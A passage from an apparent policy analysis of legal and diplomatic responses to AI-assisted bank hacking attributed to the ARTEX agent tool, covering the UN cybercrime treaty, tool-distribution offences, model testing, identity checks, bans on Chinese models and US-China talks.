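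The UN adopted its own cybercrime treaty in December 2024, and this one includes China. It requires members to criminalise unauthorised access and the misuse of hacking devices (Gulf Times, *Qatar joins the global community's united fight against cybercrime*), and it sets up ways to preserve and share evidence. It is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications and still took more than two and a half years to come into force.

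Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the UN cybercrime treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. China, Germany and North Korea have signed it, while South Korea, Japan and the United States are not on the list. UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, says it remains open for signature until 31 December 2026. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, plans to submit it for ratification by the end of the year with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*.

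If the treaty were in force and both countries had joined, South Korea could ask China to urgently preserve DeepSeek's records, a real improvement on an ordinary request. China could still refuse to extradite its citizen, but it would then have to submit the case to its own prosecutors if South Korea asked. Members can also limit how they use the treaty for extradition. Vietnam, for example, will treat it as a legal basis for extradition only with countries that do the same.

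Critics fear that governments will use the treaty against more than hackers. Its evidence rules cover any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes political speech. Open Net's *Calling on the Korean Government to Decline Accession* (2025) argues that ratification would significantly weaken human rights protections in Korea.

Governments are already discussing an additional protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, with a UN meeting due in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes two ambitious proposals. China wants to criminalise the deliberate use of AI to spread false information. It also proposes possible liability for companies that provide technical support, advertising or payment services to customers they knew, or should have known, were committing crimes.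 Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI and contains a catch-all offence for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems.

An AI-specific offence would add little in the bank case, because the existing treaty covers a break-in whether a person or a program enters the commands. China's "should have known" test could matter more. If "technical support" includes supplying a model, the test might apply to DeepSeek, whose servers may have processed the requests behind the attack. But it could also make a small German host liable for failing to read its customers' traffic, and governments could use it to make companies police political content.

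Anjum and Abdalla report that the EU wants any new offence to be narrow and based on evidence of a gap. Britain would first ask whether the convention and other international agreements are insufficient, and Norway opposes new offences where technology hasn't materially changed the crime. This caution is reasonable because there is so little experience of using the convention.

### Sanctions and server seizures

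Governments can impose sanctions on a suspect they can't arrest. Sanctions typically freeze the target's assets and forbid people in the sanctioning country to do business with the target. A government needs a name to sanction someone, and Korean police apparently don't have one. Sanctions also do little to a person with no foreign assets or travel plans, though they have more effect on a company with customers and suppliers abroad.

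Authorities can seize hacking infrastructure without naming a suspect. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind QScan and QTRouter, which a Chinese contractor group had used to scan targets and hide its traffic. Kang Lee reports that the group's employer worked for China's Ministry of State Security and military. Workers' machines connected to central domains, so losing those domains could disrupt the whole network. But the operation had been running since May 2018, more than eight years before the seizure.

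ARTEX has no comparable centre, since each operator installs a separate copy. If German police seized the server in our example, they would stop that installation and might recover its logs and stolen data, but the operator could install another copy elsewhere within hours. The seizure would therefore be more useful for gathering evidence than for ending the attacks.

### Whether publishing ARTEX is an offence

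Article 6 of the Budapest Convention requires members to criminalise making or distributing a hacking tool, but only if the tool is designed or adapted primarily for committing a computer crime and the person making or distributing it intends it to be used for one. The drafters expected the design requirement to exclude most dual-use tools. The article also expressly exempts authorised testing.

Li Puhua, the reported developer of ARTEX, would have a good defence under these rules, since he offered the tool for authorised testing. 정 reports that ARTEX won a Chinese competition for attack-and-defence agents in September, and that Li added a written ban on malicious use after the bank attacks. A prosecutor would need evidence that Li intended the crimes, though the ban alone proves little because it is easy to add.

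Any charge would come under a country's own law, because the convention isn't a criminal code. In 2009, Germany's highest court held that the country's offence does not cover a program merely because someone could use it for crime. In the United States, Taylor Huddleston received 33 months in prison in 2018 for a remote-access program called NanoCore. He had sold it on a hacking forum and admitted knowing that some buyers intended to break into computers, but nothing comparable is public about Li.

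Members can also opt out of most of the provision on tools. The UN treaty's version, Article 11, allows a similar reservation, and Azerbaijan has used it to treat minor cases as non-criminal violations.

Article 285 of China's Criminal Law is potentially stricter. Its third paragraph covers providing a tool specially made for intruding into computers, and providing any tool to someone the provider knows is committing such a crime. Under a 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecutors, a tool is "specially" made for intrusion if it can get past security and take data or control a system without permission. Read literally, that definition includes ARTEX. Under the same interpretation, supplying such a tool 20 times is generally serious enough to prosecute, and a popular GitHub project could pass that total in a day.

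But the same reading would cover most penetration-testing software, which Chinese companies use openly. A prosecutor would therefore probably look for proof of what Li knew. He withdrew the code a week after the bank attacks reached the news, so he had little time to keep supplying it knowingly. The FBI dates malicious use to at least August, but that doesn't show he knew about it. Someone who now sells a paid edition to customers they know are attacking banks would have a much weaker defense.

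As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public charges against Li or whoever attacked the banks. Foreign prosecutors would face the same extradition problem with Li as with the attacker.

### Faster testing and slower releases

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that allied governments jointly test new Chinese models and publish the results quickly. It cites the American and British assessment of Kimi K3 as evidence that this can be done in days. CAISI had also tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing programme.

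Japan published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 about a month after the bank attacks. An earlier test of the models involved might have persuaded the banks to check neglected systems sooner. However, South Korea's top financial regulator admitted that the official response had been inadequate "in some very basic areas", so a lack of warnings wasn't the only problem. The main objection to testing is that it gives nobody the power to stop a release, so it helps only if someone acts on the result.

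A longer staged release would have made little difference. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 by early September, a few weeks before the attacks. If it had held them back until November, the attacker could still have used the model through a subscription, and was already using DeepSeek's model for most of the work. To make a difference, several developers would have to act together and restrict hosted access as well as weights. That would also keep the models from defenders, which is the strongest argument against a long delay.

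### Identity checks and download sites

Identity checks could have helped more with the investigation than with preventing the attack. If the German host had verified its customer, police might have had a name, a payment trail and perhaps a photograph. A check on the DeepSeek account would have produced similar evidence, but China would have controlled access to it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but it did not finalise the rule before the administration changed a year later.

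Capable criminals can get round identity checks. The FBI reports that ARTEX agents have created computing resources inside victims' cloud accounts, where the verified customer is the victim. Greig describes another campaign, found by Amazon, that used live deepfakes to try to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Illegal resellers would ignore the rule. Every honest customer would also have to give identity documents to more companies, and hackers could steal the documents from any of them. Checks therefore make most sense for large rentals of AI hardware and for accounts with reduced safeguards.

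Laws could require download sites to remove dangerous tools when someone reports them, or to record who downloads them. The developer withdrew ARTEX only after the attacks, and GitHub apparently had no public warning beforehand. A removal duty could have covered the thousands of later copies, but not the one the attacker already had. Download records would have given police a long list of accounts, most of them belonging to researchers and curious programmers.

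The main objection is that such a duty would also make sites remove tools that defenders need. American courts have treated computer code as protected speech in some circumstances, so a broad US duty would probably face a constitutional challenge. A narrower rule could require sites to preserve records about a particular tool when police ask. This would do less to limit the tool's spread, but police could use the records to identify the people who adapted ARTEX for crime.

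### Banning Chinese models

Just Security opposes an outright ban but supports restrictions backed by test results. The Commerce Department could bar US firms from hosting particular Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. It used the same authority against the Russian security company Kaspersky in 2024, and against Chinese technology in connected cars in 2025.

Such a rule would not have stopped an attacker in China from using DeepSeek. It might have affected the sessions that ran GLM-5.3 through Claude Code, if Anthropic had to block Claude Code from connecting to Chinese services. But ARTEX didn't depend on Claude Code, which plenty of open-source programs could have replaced.

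A ban could make investigations harder. If an attacker uses a Chinese model on an American host, US courts can order the host to produce records, but a ban would push some users towards Chinese services or their own machines. It would also hinder defenders such as Hugging Face and, as Just Security acknowledges, couldn't recall weights already downloaded.

### US-China talks

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit between the two countries. President Trump said in November that he and President Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

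This is the only one of these proposals aimed at the Chinese government, which could arrest a suspect in Guangdong and order DeepSeek to produce its records. An American official could have used such a channel to pass on the German server's address and ask China to preserve the matching DeepSeek account. But South Korea isn't part of the arrangement, so it would have had to persuade Washington to raise the case or use its own contacts in Beijing. It is also unclear whether a bank robbery counts as an AI incident, or whether the channel is only for accidents and systems that escape control.

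The United States and China set a precedent in 2015, when they agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to set up a hotline. China reportedly arrested several hackers whom US officials had identified, but the cooperation faded as relations worsened. A new channel could fail in the same way, and it would be least useful in cases such as Vapor Panda's, where US officials would be asking for help from a government they suspect of being behind the attack.
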